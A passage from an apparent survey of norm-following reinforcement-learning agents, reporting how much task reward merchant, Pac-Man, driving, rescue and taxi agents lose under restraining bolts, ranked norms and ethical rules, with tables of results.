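| Avoid danger; if attacked there, unload your goods | Unloads in the first dangerous area, which it has to cross, and avoids the second | 5 and 120 | 2.9 and 67.7 |
| Don't cut wood, unless you are carrying none | Cuts wood once | 100 | 88.1 (the exception starts after 15 steps) |
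| Reach the market before sunset | Takes a shorter, less profitable route | 50 | – |
| Reach the market before sunset; as a lower priority, avoid danger | Crosses the first dangerous area and avoids the second | – | 15.5 and 57.5 |

In the first row, the merchant has already broken the ban on danger when it reaches the second dangerous area. If the bolt penalized only the first violation, the merchant would face no further penalty and would take the richer route through the second area. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the bolt after each violation so that it can penalize the next one.

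### A small example with known rewards

The 2024 restraining-bolt paper also works through a smaller merchant world by hand, with one dangerous square, one tree and one rock. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting each resource and 100 for unloading it at the market, and a norm forbids cutting wood. Without discounting, a merchant that ignores the norm earns 300 points and one that obeys it earns 150, so obeying the norm halves the task reward.

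A penalty smaller than this 150-point loss can prevent wood-cutting. When the merchant reaches the tree, the wood is worth 50 points immediately and another 100 at the market six steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later 100 points count for 53.1, so any penalty above 103.1 is enough to prevent cutting.

Neufeld and colleagues use this example to show why they penalize violations rather than reward compliance. Suppose the merchant instead earns a fixed reward for every step on which it doesn't break the norm. That reward also has to exceed 103.1 to stop the merchant cutting wood. But above 60.0, the merchant does better by staying in the dangerous square and trying to escape 15 times. It then loses 50 points for the damage and never reaches the market, but it collects five more compliance rewards than it would on the trip. No fixed reward can therefore both protect the tree and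 keep the merchant moving. A penalty for violations avoids this problem because the merchant earns nothing by standing still.

### Three cases with calculated weights

Ordered restraining bolts replace hand-set penalties with a ranking of norms. The method in the 2025 paper computes the convex hull and finds the policy on it that is best under the ranking. It then solves a linear programme to find the weights with the smallest sum that make this policy better than every other policy on the hull.

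In the first case, the merchant's highest priority is to reach the market before sunset and its second is to avoid danger. Every route to the market crosses a dangerous area, so it can't satisfy both norms. The calculated weights are 15.5 for failing to arrive before sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With these weights, the merchant crosses the first dangerous area, then avoids the second, although the path through it offers more resources.

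The lower-ranked norm has the larger weight, probably because the task reward already encourages the merchant to go to the market. A high-ranked norm needs only a small penalty if obeying it also serves the task. Suppose, for example, that the trip earns 42 points and crossing the first dangerous area loses 57.5. Without discounting, the merchant would be 15.5 points better off at home, so a sunset penalty just above 15.5 would make it leave. The 42 points are invented to fit the two weights, but the same reasoning applies with other rewards.

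The second case combines the ban on danger with a contrary-to-duty obligation: if the merchant enters a dangerous area and is under attack, it must unload its goods. Here the weight on entering danger is only 2.9, compared with 57.5 in the first case. This is probably because a merchant that enters the second area and obeys the rule about attacks loses its goods, so a small extra penalty is enough to keep it away. The weight on fighting is much larger, 67.7, probably because fighting saves the goods. The ranking makes no difference in this case because the two norms don't conflict.

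In the third case, a norm with a weight of 88.1 forbids cutting wood. After 15 steps, an exception permits the merchant to cut wood if it is carrying none, and the bolt then adds 88.1 points to cancel the penalty. The merchant passes the first tree only because the exception has not started yet, then cuts wood from the second and leaves the remaining trees alone.

This timing is possible because the agent keeps a separate Q-function for each norm and can include or exclude each one when it picks an action. An ordered bolt can therefore suspend a learned norm and restore it later without retraining. The designer may have to recalculate the weights, but not the hull.

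### What the weights say about cost

With only one norm, the smallest sufficient weight is the penalty per violation that just offsets the reward gained by violating it. The 88.1 in the third case means that some plan for cutting wood earns about 88 extra points per violation, with points and violations both discounted to the start of the trip. The total loss also depends on how many trees the merchant would otherwise have cut.

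Even this reading fails with two norms, because many pairs of weights can produce the same policy and the linear programme selects the pair with the smallest sum. The ban on danger has a weight of 57.5 in one case and 2.9 in another, although the ban is unchanged, so neither number measures how much income the merchant loses by obeying it or how important it is. The weights also don't account for the merchant's total income, so a weight of 88.1 could accompany a loss of a tenth of that income or nearly all of it.

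The hand-set penalties were higher than the calculated minimums. In the case with attacks, the 2024 penalties of 5 and 120 were each about 1.7 or 1.8 times the minimum. For wood-cutting, the penalty of 100 was only 14 per cent above it. The merchant followed similar routes with the hand-set penalties and the calculated ones, as expected when behaviour changes only at thresholds.

Calculating the weights takes a lot of computing power for such a small world. The first case took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and used less than 256 GB of memory. The other two ran on a machine with 16 GB. The designer has to do this only once, before training. But each norm multiplies the number of states, because the agent has to track more than its position, such as whether a deadline is running. The number of policies on the hull can grow exponentially with the number of states. With five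 actions, even ten states allow almost ten million policies. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues judged the calculation infeasible for their Pac-Man game.

### When strict priority stops the task

The sunset norm in the first case is also meant to keep the merchant from staying near home. When the ban on danger is its only norm and it is free to turn back, the merchant circles near its home until the episode ends. It has learned correctly, because staying near home breaks no norm and every trip to the market breaks one. The ethical-optimal policy therefore never delivers anything.

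To get the merchant moving in the case with attacks, the researchers changed the world so that the merchant always had to move towards the market. In the other case, they added an obligation to reach the market and ranked it above the ban on danger. This makes part of the task a norm, and the merchant then accepts one violation to complete the task.

Strict priority can cause the same problem even if a fully compliant trip is possible, because most trips carry some risk. The self-driving car stays in its garage for this reason, so it also fails to meet every lower-ranked norm that requires driving, such as a duty to take an injured passenger to hospital.

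The strict-priority Pac-Man that stood still in Neufeld's large maze probably had a different problem. It uses the task reward only to choose among actions that tie for the best norm value. In the small maze, the agent stores norm values in a table, and every move that leaves Pac-Man able to avoid violations can have a value of exactly zero. Ties are then common, and the task reward often determines the move. In the large maze, the agent estimates norm values from a few features, and these estimates rarely tie. If standing still has a slightly better estimate than moving, Pac-Man stands still, even if the difference is only an estimation error.

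Ties can also hide differences between actions. In Neufeld's 2024 journal article, the merchant first learned only whether an action broke any norm. It had to cross a dangerous area where it was forbidden to be, so fighting and unloading there both counted as violations. The two actions tied, and the merchant chose to fight because fighting earned more. Neufeld then had the merchant count violations to break ties. Fighting broke two norms and unloading broke only one, so the merchant unloaded.

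The improved agent still gave first priority to minimizing total violations over the whole trip. On a map with four dangerous areas, it entered the second because avoiding it would have forced it through two more, so it broke the norm twice instead of three times. This works only if the later violations are close enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, two violations that are each at least seven steps away count for less than one immediate violation, so the agent would choose the route with more violations. Neufeld acknowledges that a task is sometimes important enough to justify a violation, but this method doesn't allow for that.

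### A softer ranking

Neufeld and colleagues replaced strict priority in 2026 with a score that lets a large gain on one goal outweigh a small loss on a more important one. This is the score that ranked the penalty settings for the vegan norm. For two norms, it becomes

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average task reward}}{\text{maximum reward}} + b\left(1-\frac{v_{\text{low}}}{m_{\text{low}}}\right) + b^2\left(1-\frac{v_{\text{high}}}{m_{\text{high}}}\right)$$

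Here v is the average number of violations of a norm, and m is the highest number possible in one episode. The subscripts give the norm's rank, and norms of equal importance can share a rank. If b is large enough, the highest-scoring policy is the one that strict priority would choose. The researchers used b = 10, which they considered well below the value needed for this. Under this score, a car that drives with a tiny risk of collision loses a tiny amount for the risk and gains the full value of its trips.

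The parameter b is not itself a penalty. It only affects which of the tested penalty weights the researchers select.

The researchers tested how much b matters by combining two norms in Pac-Man. The higher-ranked "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, and the vegetarian norm lets him eat only the blue ghost. He can miss the deadline once per game, and he can eat the orange ghost at most twice because there are two power pellets. One missed deadline therefore lowers the score as much as eating 20 orange ghosts at b = 10, or 122 at b = 61.

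Raising b, which moves the agents towards strict priority, reduced missed deadlines only slightly, but the agents ate considerably more orange ghosts. Orange ghosts are worth points, so task reward also rose, whereas the garage car loses all of its task reward. The effect of moving towards strict priority depends on whether following the higher-ranked norm helps or hinders the task.

The chart of these results marks b values of 6.92, 11.5 and 61, which appear to be where the best set of penalties changes. If so, the researchers would have selected the same penalties with any b between about 7 and 11. The analysis is less reliable for values far from 10, because the researchers searched for penalties only at b = 10 and rescored the same trials for other values. A new search at b = 61 might have found better penalties.

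### Pac-Man with conflicting norms

The sharpest conflict in the 2026 experiments is between the hungry norm and the vegan norm, which forbids eating any ghost. The hungry norm ranks higher, so Pac-Man should eat one ghost early and then no more. In another experiment, Neufeld and colleagues added a contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. All the agents in the table trained on game features rather than images.

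| Norms | Algorithm | Task reward | Deadlines missed per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 44.24 | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 908.84 | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% |
| Hungry, vegan and stopping | DQN | 855.75 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4% |
| Hungry, vegan and stopping | PPO | 1,029.54 | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 1,222.65 | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89.4% |
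| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 1,193.99 | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86.4% |

With only the hungry and vegan norms, the DQN agents averaged 44 points and the PPO agents 909, although their baselines were within 9 points of each other. A perfect and very lucky agent that ate just one ghost could score 1,195, which is 600 below the maximum without norms. This limit is the same for both algorithms, so the 865-point gap between them must come from what the agents learned.

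The DQN agents ate 0.94 fewer ghosts per game than the PPO agents, so closer obedience to the vegan norm explains only 188 points of the 865-point gap between their scores. The other 677 points, or 78 per cent, come from winning fewer games and from differences in food and steps. The DQN agents that followed the vegan norm alone won 93 per cent of their games and scored 869, so avoiding ghosts doesn't require playing this badly. Eating fewer ghosts was also a kind of failure, since the higher-ranked norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost.

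The violation counts suggest that the DQN agents went wrong by keeping their score below 100. An agent receives the vegan penalty if it eats a ghost and the hungry penalty if it reaches 100 points without eating one. Staying below 100 avoids both penalties but gives up almost the whole task. The agents missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent, so in about half the games they did neither, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. Some of these games may have ended in early collisions. But the average score is too high for every game without a win to have ended that way, so Pac-Man must sometimes have survived without finishing the maze.

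Poorly suited penalties may have contributed, because the researchers chose them by testing PPO agents and then reused them for DQN. But they can't be the whole explanation, because DQN also did much worse than PPO on this pair of norms in preliminary tests with hand-set penalties.

Adding the obligation to stop raised the DQN agents' score from 44 to 856. Pac-Man loses 1 point per ghost by stopping and gains no new way to earn points, so the norms themselves can't explain the improvement. The researchers searched for new penalties for this set of norms, and the network also received information about the state of the extra norm. Either change could have helped the agents learn. The DQN agents never failed to stop, and the PPO agents failed about three times per thousand games.

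The PPO agents give a better estimate of how many points are lost to the conflict. With the hungry and vegan norms, they earned 590 points (39 per cent) less than their baseline. They lost about 522 of those points by eating fewer ghosts and 35 by winning fewer games. They still ate 1.03 ghosts per game, but the hungry norm requires them to eat one. They ate more than one ghost in only 5.6 per cent of games, and in 1.6 per cent they ate one but missed the deadline.

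Allowing Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost removes the conflict, because he can then meet the deadline without breaking the ban. With this permission, the loss fell to 18 per cent for DQN and 20 per cent for PPO, although both still ate some orange ghosts. A second set of penalties made the DQN agents more compliant. Per game, they missed 0.078 deadlines instead of 0.173 and ate 0.052 orange ghosts instead of 0.206. Their average score fell by only 41 points, to 1,182.

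## Driving and traffic experiments

Following norms may reduce task reward less in driving than in Pac-Man, because a crash usually ends the trip as well as hurting someone, so even an agent that drives only for reward has a reason to avoid crashes. Other driving norms, such as slowing down near a crowd, only add time to the trip. Researchers have tested both kinds of norm, but few experiments measured the lost reward.

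### Early experiments with babies, cats and stranded people

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran three early experiments with norms that the task reward leaves out. Their method compares the agent's choices with records of human behaviour, then subtracts reward for actions people almost never take and adds reward for actions they strongly prefer. Wu and Lin generated these records artificially from the ethical rules they wanted the agent to learn, so the results don't show how well the method would work with records of real people.

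In the milk-fetching task, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to reach some milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 points when it reaches the milk and loses 1 point for each step before that. The room contains sixteen babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one.

The shortest trip takes 18 steps and earns 3 points, and 48,620 routes are that short. The robot loses no reward if one of these routes avoids the quiet babies and passes enough crying ones. Any detour adds at least two steps, and two extra steps would cut the reward from 3 points to 1.

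In both driving tasks, the agent drives on a road with several lanes and is faster than all the other cars. It loses 20 points for a collision and earns 0.5 points whenever it drives straight ahead instead of changing lanes. In the avoiding task, injured cats lie in some lanes, and the agent should not run them over. In the rescuing task, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the agent picks them up by driving through their positions, which takes no time.

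| Task | Task reward, compared with the plain agent | Ethical counts, compared with the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching milk | Training converged about as well | Fewer quiet babies hurt, more crying babies comforted |
| Driving and avoiding | No significant difference | Far fewer cats hit |
| Driving and rescuing | Slightly lower | Far more people rescued |

Wu and Lin published these results as curves without listing final scores, so the losses can't be expressed as percentages.

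The scoring rules help explain why the losses were small. Dodging a cat usually takes one lane change, which lowers the car's score by half a point, while a collision lowers it by 40 times as much. Rescuing someone is harder than avoiding a cat because the car has to reach one particular lane, whereas it can avoid a cat by being in any other lane. The number of collisions hardly changed in the rescuing task, so most of the lost reward probably came from extra lane changes.

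The comparison may slightly favour the ethical agents, because the researchers reported each method's best performance across different settings, and the ethical method had two more settings to adjust.

### Norms that add travel time

Svegliato and colleagues calculated how much longer a car takes to cross a city when it follows different ethical rules. The speed limits are 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways, and the car can drive at the limit, 10 below it or 10 above it. Each road the car turns onto has heavy pedestrian traffic 20 per cent of the time and light pedestrian traffic otherwise. Without ethical rules, the car takes the shortest route and speeds all the way.

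The researchers computed the best policies from a known model of the city instead of training the car by trial and error. They tested three kinds of rule, each based loosely on a moral theory. Under divine command theory, the car must never enter certain forbidden states. Under prima facie duties, it may neglect its duties as long as the expected total penalty stays within a tolerance. Under virtue ethics, it may do only what a moral exemplar has done in the same situation.

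The table shows the price of morality, the value lost by the best ethical policy, for three trips.

| Rules | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
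| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Imitating cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Imitating cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The ban on speeding adds proportionally more time on slower roads. Driving at the limit instead of 10 miles per hour above it adds 40 per cent to the cruising time on a city street, 22 per cent on a county road and 13 per cent on a highway. The loss from the ban can therefore vary with the roads the car uses.

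A car that imitates cautious drivers loses exactly as much time as one that follows the two bans together, because both drive at the limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The moral theory behind a rule doesn't affect the lost time if the car drives the same way.

Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 roughly halves the loss on the first two trips but reduces it by only about a fifth on the third. With no tolerance, the duties would require the car to drive exactly as it does under the two bans, so the loss on trip 1 would be 21.13 per cent. The first three units of tolerance reduce that loss by 5.06 percentage points, the next three by 4.11 and the last three by 4.05. The gains shrink in the same way on the other two trips. The car uses its tolerance first where neglecting a duty saves the most time, just as the reward lost per violation avoided rises along a convex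 hull.

These optimal policies can also be random. With a tolerance of 9, the car speeds on the first road with a probability that keeps its expected penalty within the tolerance. The tolerance doesn't translate directly into a number of violations, because different violations have different penalties.

Avoiding highways and crowded places, such as the school and the college, adds about 2 percentage points to the loss on trip 3 but 72 on trip 2. The difference probably depends on whether the city has another short route. In one example, the car normally takes three roads to reach the office but needs five when it has to avoid the highway.

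### Combining rules on the same map

Stojanovski and colleagues rebuilt this city in their 2023 study of Ethical Markov Decision Processes, models that record the moral values each action promotes or betrays. The car first minimizes harm, then does as much good as possible, and only then minimizes travel time. The researchers again calculated policies from a known model but tested more of the rules separately.

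| Rules | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on speeding | 25.82% | 26.25% | 34.22% |
| Ban on inconsiderate driving | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both bans | 36.12% | 36.98% | 43.59% |
| Duty not to drive slowly in light pedestrian traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duty to drive slowly in heavy pedestrian traffic | 15.47% | 15.98% | 22.46% |
| Both duties | 15.47% | 15.98% | 22.46% |
| Following a cautious example | 36.12% | 36.98% | 43.59% |
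| Avoiding highways and schools | 11.54% | 52.22% | 0% |
| Following a cautious example and avoiding highways and schools | 64.38% | 127.73% | 50.28% |

The ban on inconsiderate driving probably caused zero loss because of a loophole. In the 2021 version, this ban covers driving at the speed limit in heavy pedestrian traffic, but not speeding, which has its own ban. A car that only has to avoid inconsiderate driving can therefore keep speeding past the crowd. Stojanovski and colleagues describe their version as covering high speeds too, but a ban that broad should cause the same loss as the duty to drive slowly in heavy traffic, so the zero loss fits only the narrower ban. A norm may not reduce reward simply because it fails to prevent the behaviour its designer had in mind.

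On trip 1, driving slowly in heavy pedestrian traffic causes a loss of 15.47 per cent if the car still speeds everywhere else. Keeping to the limit in light traffic as well raises the loss to 36.12 per cent. Heavy traffic accounts for about 43 per cent of that total, although the car meets it on only about one road in five, assuming the study kept the original probabilities. Slowing from 10 miles per hour above the limit to 10 below it in heavy traffic adds a lot of time, especially on city streets.

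On trip 3, avoiding highways and schools causes no loss by itself, presumably because the fastest route already avoids them. But it adds 6.69 percentage points to the loss of a car that also drives cautiously. Cautious driving slows the car proportionally more on city streets than on highways, so the best cautious route probably uses a highway, which the car must then avoid.

Neither study's model includes crashes, so the results can't show any benefit from careful driving preventing a crash that would have ended a trip early. They reflect only the time the car loses by following the norms.

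### An agent that limits risk to others

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained an agent called EthicAR in a simulator that replays real traffic from six US cities. They used 1,300 scenarios for training and 75 others for testing. EthicAR chooses a target speed and position on the road, and conventional control software drives the car to match them.

The task reward gives the agent points for speed and progress, and 25 points for reaching the destination. It subtracts points for jerky driving, as well as 15 points for leaving the road, 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Even the baseline is therefore penalized for hitting people.

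The researchers measure the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The harm to road user A in a collision with B depends on how suddenly A's speed would change:

$$R_A = P \cdot H_A, \qquad H_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_a}}, \qquad \Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here m is mass and v<sub>rel</sub> is the relative speed of the two. The constants come from earlier research, and c<sub>a</sub> depends on the direction of impact. If a 1,600-kilogram car hits a stationary 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a speed change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. The estimated harm is therefore much greater for the pedestrian. For each planned movement, the researchers use the highest risk at any moment.

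In the "ethical" mode, the agent's cost combines the average risk to everyone, the inequality between their risks, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. The "selfish" mode counts only the average risk to the agent's own car. Training automatically adjusts the penalty weight to try to keep the total expected cost below a limit of 1.0, 0.75 or 0.6.

The "standard" baseline uses the same kind of network without the risk cost. The researchers also tested a version with a fixed penalty and no limit, one without memory of earlier moments, and one without extra training on rare, risky situations.

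| Agent | Limit | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Fixed penalty, ethical | – | 0.045 | 0.158 |
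| No memory, ethical | 0.6 | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| No extra training on risky situations, ethical | 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.165 |

At the strictest limit, the ethical agent reduced the risk to others by 82 per cent and the risk to its own car by 65 per cent. Tightening its limit from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the risk to others by 28 per cent. But the results vary widely, with a spread of 0.074 around the ethical agent's 0.071, so small differences between agents could easily be due to chance.

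Li and Okhrin report a single figure for risk to pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, so we can't tell how much each group benefited. They also don't report average speeds or how many trips the agents completed. They do report comfort, and protecting others didn't make the ride noticeably rougher. The ethical agent's acceleration stayed within comfortable limits, while the selfish agent accelerated slightly harder and drove somewhat more jerkily, but still acceptably.

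The study doesn't report how much task reward the agents lost. The agents reached similar rewards during training, but the published curves compare only agents in the ethical mode, so they don't show how much reward the standard agent would have earned. The curves also cover only the loosest limit.

Even a full comparison of rewards might not show the time lost to careful driving. Below the desired speed, the speed reward at each step is proportional to the car's speed. A car driving half as fast earns half as much per step but takes twice as many steps to cover the same distance, so its total speed reward is the same before discounting. The progress reward also depends on distance, so a slow agent could finish with the same undiscounted reward as a fast one, as long as the scenario didn't end before it arrived. Measuring that loss would require travel times as well as rewards.

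### Choosing what to hit

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes a single decision. When braking can no longer prevent a collision, it chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 such scenarios and represented each as a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They designed the lists to match a driving simulator but did not run the agent in it.

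The utilitarian variant should choose the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. The researchers trained one agent directly on a reward for doing so, and another mainly on a reward learned from two people's judgements about which actions were more ethical. The agent trained on the judgements chose the utilitarian action in only 42.5 per cent of the 40 test cases. It never swerved left, although that was the correct choice in half of the 200 scenarios. The agent trained directly on the utilitarian reward reached a peak accuracy of 90.3 per cent, but no whole number of cases out of 40 gives that percentage, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

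Mbrice and colleagues argue that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to swerving into someone, and that the agent learned this preference. They also found that the learned reward overfitted to noise in the raters' judgements. With only two raters, it is hard to tell a moral preference from noise.

The Kantian variant always stays on course, so a program could give the correct answer every time without using any information about the scenario. The researchers used this variant to check that the training process worked. Staying on course is also the utilitarian choice in 60 of the 200 scenarios, so the two variants disagree in the other 140 (70 per cent).

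The study reports no loss of task reward because the agent has no trip to complete. It measures how accurately the agent follows a moral rule, and those accuracy figures can't be converted into lost driving reward. The collision is also unavoidable, so even the ethical action couldn't lead to a completed trip.

### When avoiding a crash also helps the task

Avoiding crashes can offset the reward an agent loses by driving carefully, but only if the baseline crashes often enough. Under Li and Okhrin's scoring, an agent that hits another vehicle loses 10 points and misses both the 25 points for arriving and any reward on the rest of the route. If a norm otherwise lowered the reward by 1 point per trip, it would have to prevent roughly one crash in every 35 trips to make up for that loss.

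Some of the scenarios the researchers describe in detail support this explanation. In one, another vehicle turns onto the main road in front of the agent, which has the right of way. The standard agent keeps going and crashes, while EthicAR lets the other vehicle in. In another, a vehicle turns left across the agent's path, and the standard agent crashes again. Giving up the right of way here lets the agent continue its trip, though it might look like over-compliance. The researchers chose these scenarios as illustrations and don't report a crash rate for all 75 tests, so we don't know how much reward such cases saved overall.

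The selfish agent's cost included only the risk to its own car, yet it achieved between 78 and 93 per cent of the ethical agent's reduction in risk to others, depending on the limit. This is broader evidence that protecting oneself and protecting others overlap, which makes sense because a collision involves both parties. It doesn't show that either agent earned more task reward.

The explanation fails in other scenarios. When two vehicles turned left across each other's paths, the standard agent came within 0.4 seconds of a collision but didn't crash. The near miss put the other driver at high risk but didn't reduce the agent's reward. On a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist while the other agents tried to overtake. Waiting protected the cyclist but probably took longer, and the published results don't show how much longer.

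Even when a norm doesn't prevent crashes, the reward an agent loses by following it depends on what the agent has to do instead. The cats in Wu and Lin's experiment don't affect the task reward, and the car loses little reward by changing lanes to avoid them. In Svegliato and colleagues' city experiment, the car has to slow down over long stretches or take another route, so it loses much more.

Protecting others may sometimes put the car itself at more risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a study of how automated cars plan their movements, found that balancing the risks of all road users reduced overall risk the most but left the car itself at slightly higher risk. EthicAR's own car, by contrast, faced less risk in the ethical mode than in the selfish mode at two of the three limits. This doesn't prove that concern for others makes a car safer, because the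 two modes calculate cost differently and the same numerical limit may be stricter in one of them.

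## Errands and rescues in gridworlds

In the driving experiments, avoiding crashes often helped agents both follow the norm and do the task. Gridworlds make it easier to separate the two, because researchers can choose whether breaking a norm also slows the agent down and test the same agents under both conditions.

### Hazards on the way to a victim

In an experiment in *Moral Rebel Agents*, a rescue vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, and a user assigns it one of them. The vehicle completes its task if it picks up this victim within 45 time units and then brings him to a safe haven in one corner. It can carry two people. Five 4-by-4 hazard zones represent dangers such as fire or flooding, and every move into a hazard square counts as a violation.

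In the version without a time penalty, every move takes one unit of time. In the version with the penalty, a move into a hazard square takes six units instead of one, so breaking the norm also delays the rescue.

The five agents follow fixed decision rules and learn nothing. They all start with a plan for reaching the assigned victim and differ only in when they change it:

- The amoral agent never changes its plan. It drives through hazards and ignores the other victims.
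- The deontic agent avoids hazards and ignores the other victims.
- The utilitarian agent drives through hazards and picks up other victims within five squares if this raises a utility score.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent also picks up other victims, but avoids hazards.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes at most one extra rescue, and only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

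The researchers ran every agent on 1,000 random scenarios in each version. The table shows how often the agents completed the assigned rescue.

| Agent | With time penalty | Without time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

With the time penalty, avoiding hazards raised task completion by 8.7 percentage points, even though the amoral agent's only goal was the assigned rescue. Without the penalty, avoiding hazards lowered task completion by 18.9 points. The three agents that avoid hazards committed no violations in either version.

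The time limits explain the amoral agent's results. Two squares on this grid are at most 38 moves apart, so a vehicle that loses no time in hazards always arrives within 45 units. With the penalty, crossing a whole zone adds 20 units, so the vehicle can reach only victims within 25 moves in time. The amoral agent took these routes because its plan ignored the delay. An agent that chose the fastest route would have avoided many hazards without any norm, so part of the deontic agent's advantage comes from a weak baseline.

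The deontic agent probably failed mostly because it never enters a hazard square, so it can't pick up a victim who is inside one. If the researchers placed victims and zones at random, about 18 per cent of the assigned victims would be inside a hazard zone, which is close to the agent's failure rate of about 19 per cent. The norm therefore seems to have prevented rescues inside hazard zones but made almost no difference when the vehicle could drive round them.

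### Stopping for other victims

The same experiment shows how much task completion the agents lost by helping people they had not been ordered to help. The comparisons all come from the version without the time penalty.

| Norm added | Agents compared | Task completion | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hazards | Amoral and deontic | 100% → 81.1% | 18.9 |
| Avoid hazards | Utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic | 63.3% → 50.7% | 12.6 |
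| Help others | Amoral and utilitarian | 100% → 63.3% | 36.7 |
| Help others | Deontic and utilitarian-deontic | 81.1% → 50.7% | 30.4 |
| Help others if the assigned rescue remains possible | Deontic and dutiful | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0 |

Helping others lowered task completion about twice as much as avoiding hazards did, but the last row shows that most of this loss was unnecessary.

The utilitarian agent helps too readily because it looks ahead only to the pickup when it calculates utility. It counts 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each victim on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, along with points for time and hazards. Before a detour, it compares its current utility with its utility just after picking up the extra victim. The pickup adds 50 points and a short detour subtracts only a few, so the agent nearly always makes the detour. It doesn't account for the chance that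 the assigned victim will die later because of the delay.

The dutiful agent checks for this outcome. It rescued an average of 1.54 victims per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Excluding assigned victims, the dutiful agent rescued 0.73 people per mission and the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 0.85. The utilitarian-deontic agent saved fewer people overall because it lost more of its assigned victims.

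In this world, the agent loses very little task reward by helping others if it declines detours that would make it miss its deadline. But a user who valued every victim equally would want the agent to abandon its assigned victim whenever that saved two others.

### A taxi that waits until it may speed

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* tests learning agents in four versions of a taxi world. The first, Taxi-A, is a 10 by 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi earns 100 points for taking a passenger to a building. It loses 1 point per step at normal speed, half a point per step at high speed, and 10 points for hitting a wall. One passenger waits on the road. The other waits at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for picking her up, to account for her walk.

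Three norms forbid the taxi from driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. The last two have exceptions that depend on the time of day. In the evening, which begins after 15 steps, a taxi with a passenger counts as late and may speed. A taxi may also stop on the road while it is in service, unless there is parking nearby.

The experiments compare two Q-learning agents. One gives the norms strict priority over reward. The other first keeps every action whose expected violations are within a fixed tolerance of the minimum, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. If three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20, the strict agent picks the first, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 picks the second.

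| Variant | What changes | Task reward after training | Best reward without violations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | – | 77 | 79 | 0 |
| Taxi-B | Time before the pickup is free; the pickup earns 45 or 50 points | 140.5 | 140.5 | 0 |
| Taxi-C | The speeding exception fails at random, 10% of the time | – | – | 0 |
| Taxi-D | New map with a short cut across the pavement | Higher for the tolerant agent | – | 0 (strict), 1 (tolerant) |

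The thesis reports a single score for both agents in Taxi-A and Taxi-B. In Taxi-A, the taxi loses two points by taking a step back and forth, because it can't tell exactly when the morning ends. In Taxi-D, the tolerant agent crossed the pavement and the strict one went round it, but the thesis doesn't report how many points the short cut was worth.

None of the tests includes a taxi without norms, so the reward lost by following them is unknown. The scoring rules do set an upper limit on the loss, because no taxi could earn more than 100 points in Taxi-A or 150 in Taxi-B. The norms therefore lower the best possible reward by less than 21 points (21 per cent) in Taxi-A and less than 9.5 points (about 6 per cent) in Taxi-B.

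In Taxi-A, the taxi loses 1 point for each step it waits and saves only half a point for each fast step later, so waiting for the evening raises its total reward only if the rest of the trip is more than twice as long as the wait. Taxi-B removes the time penalty before the pickup to test what the taxi does when it loses no points by waiting. The trained taxi delays the pickup until evening and then speeds to the building with its passenger.

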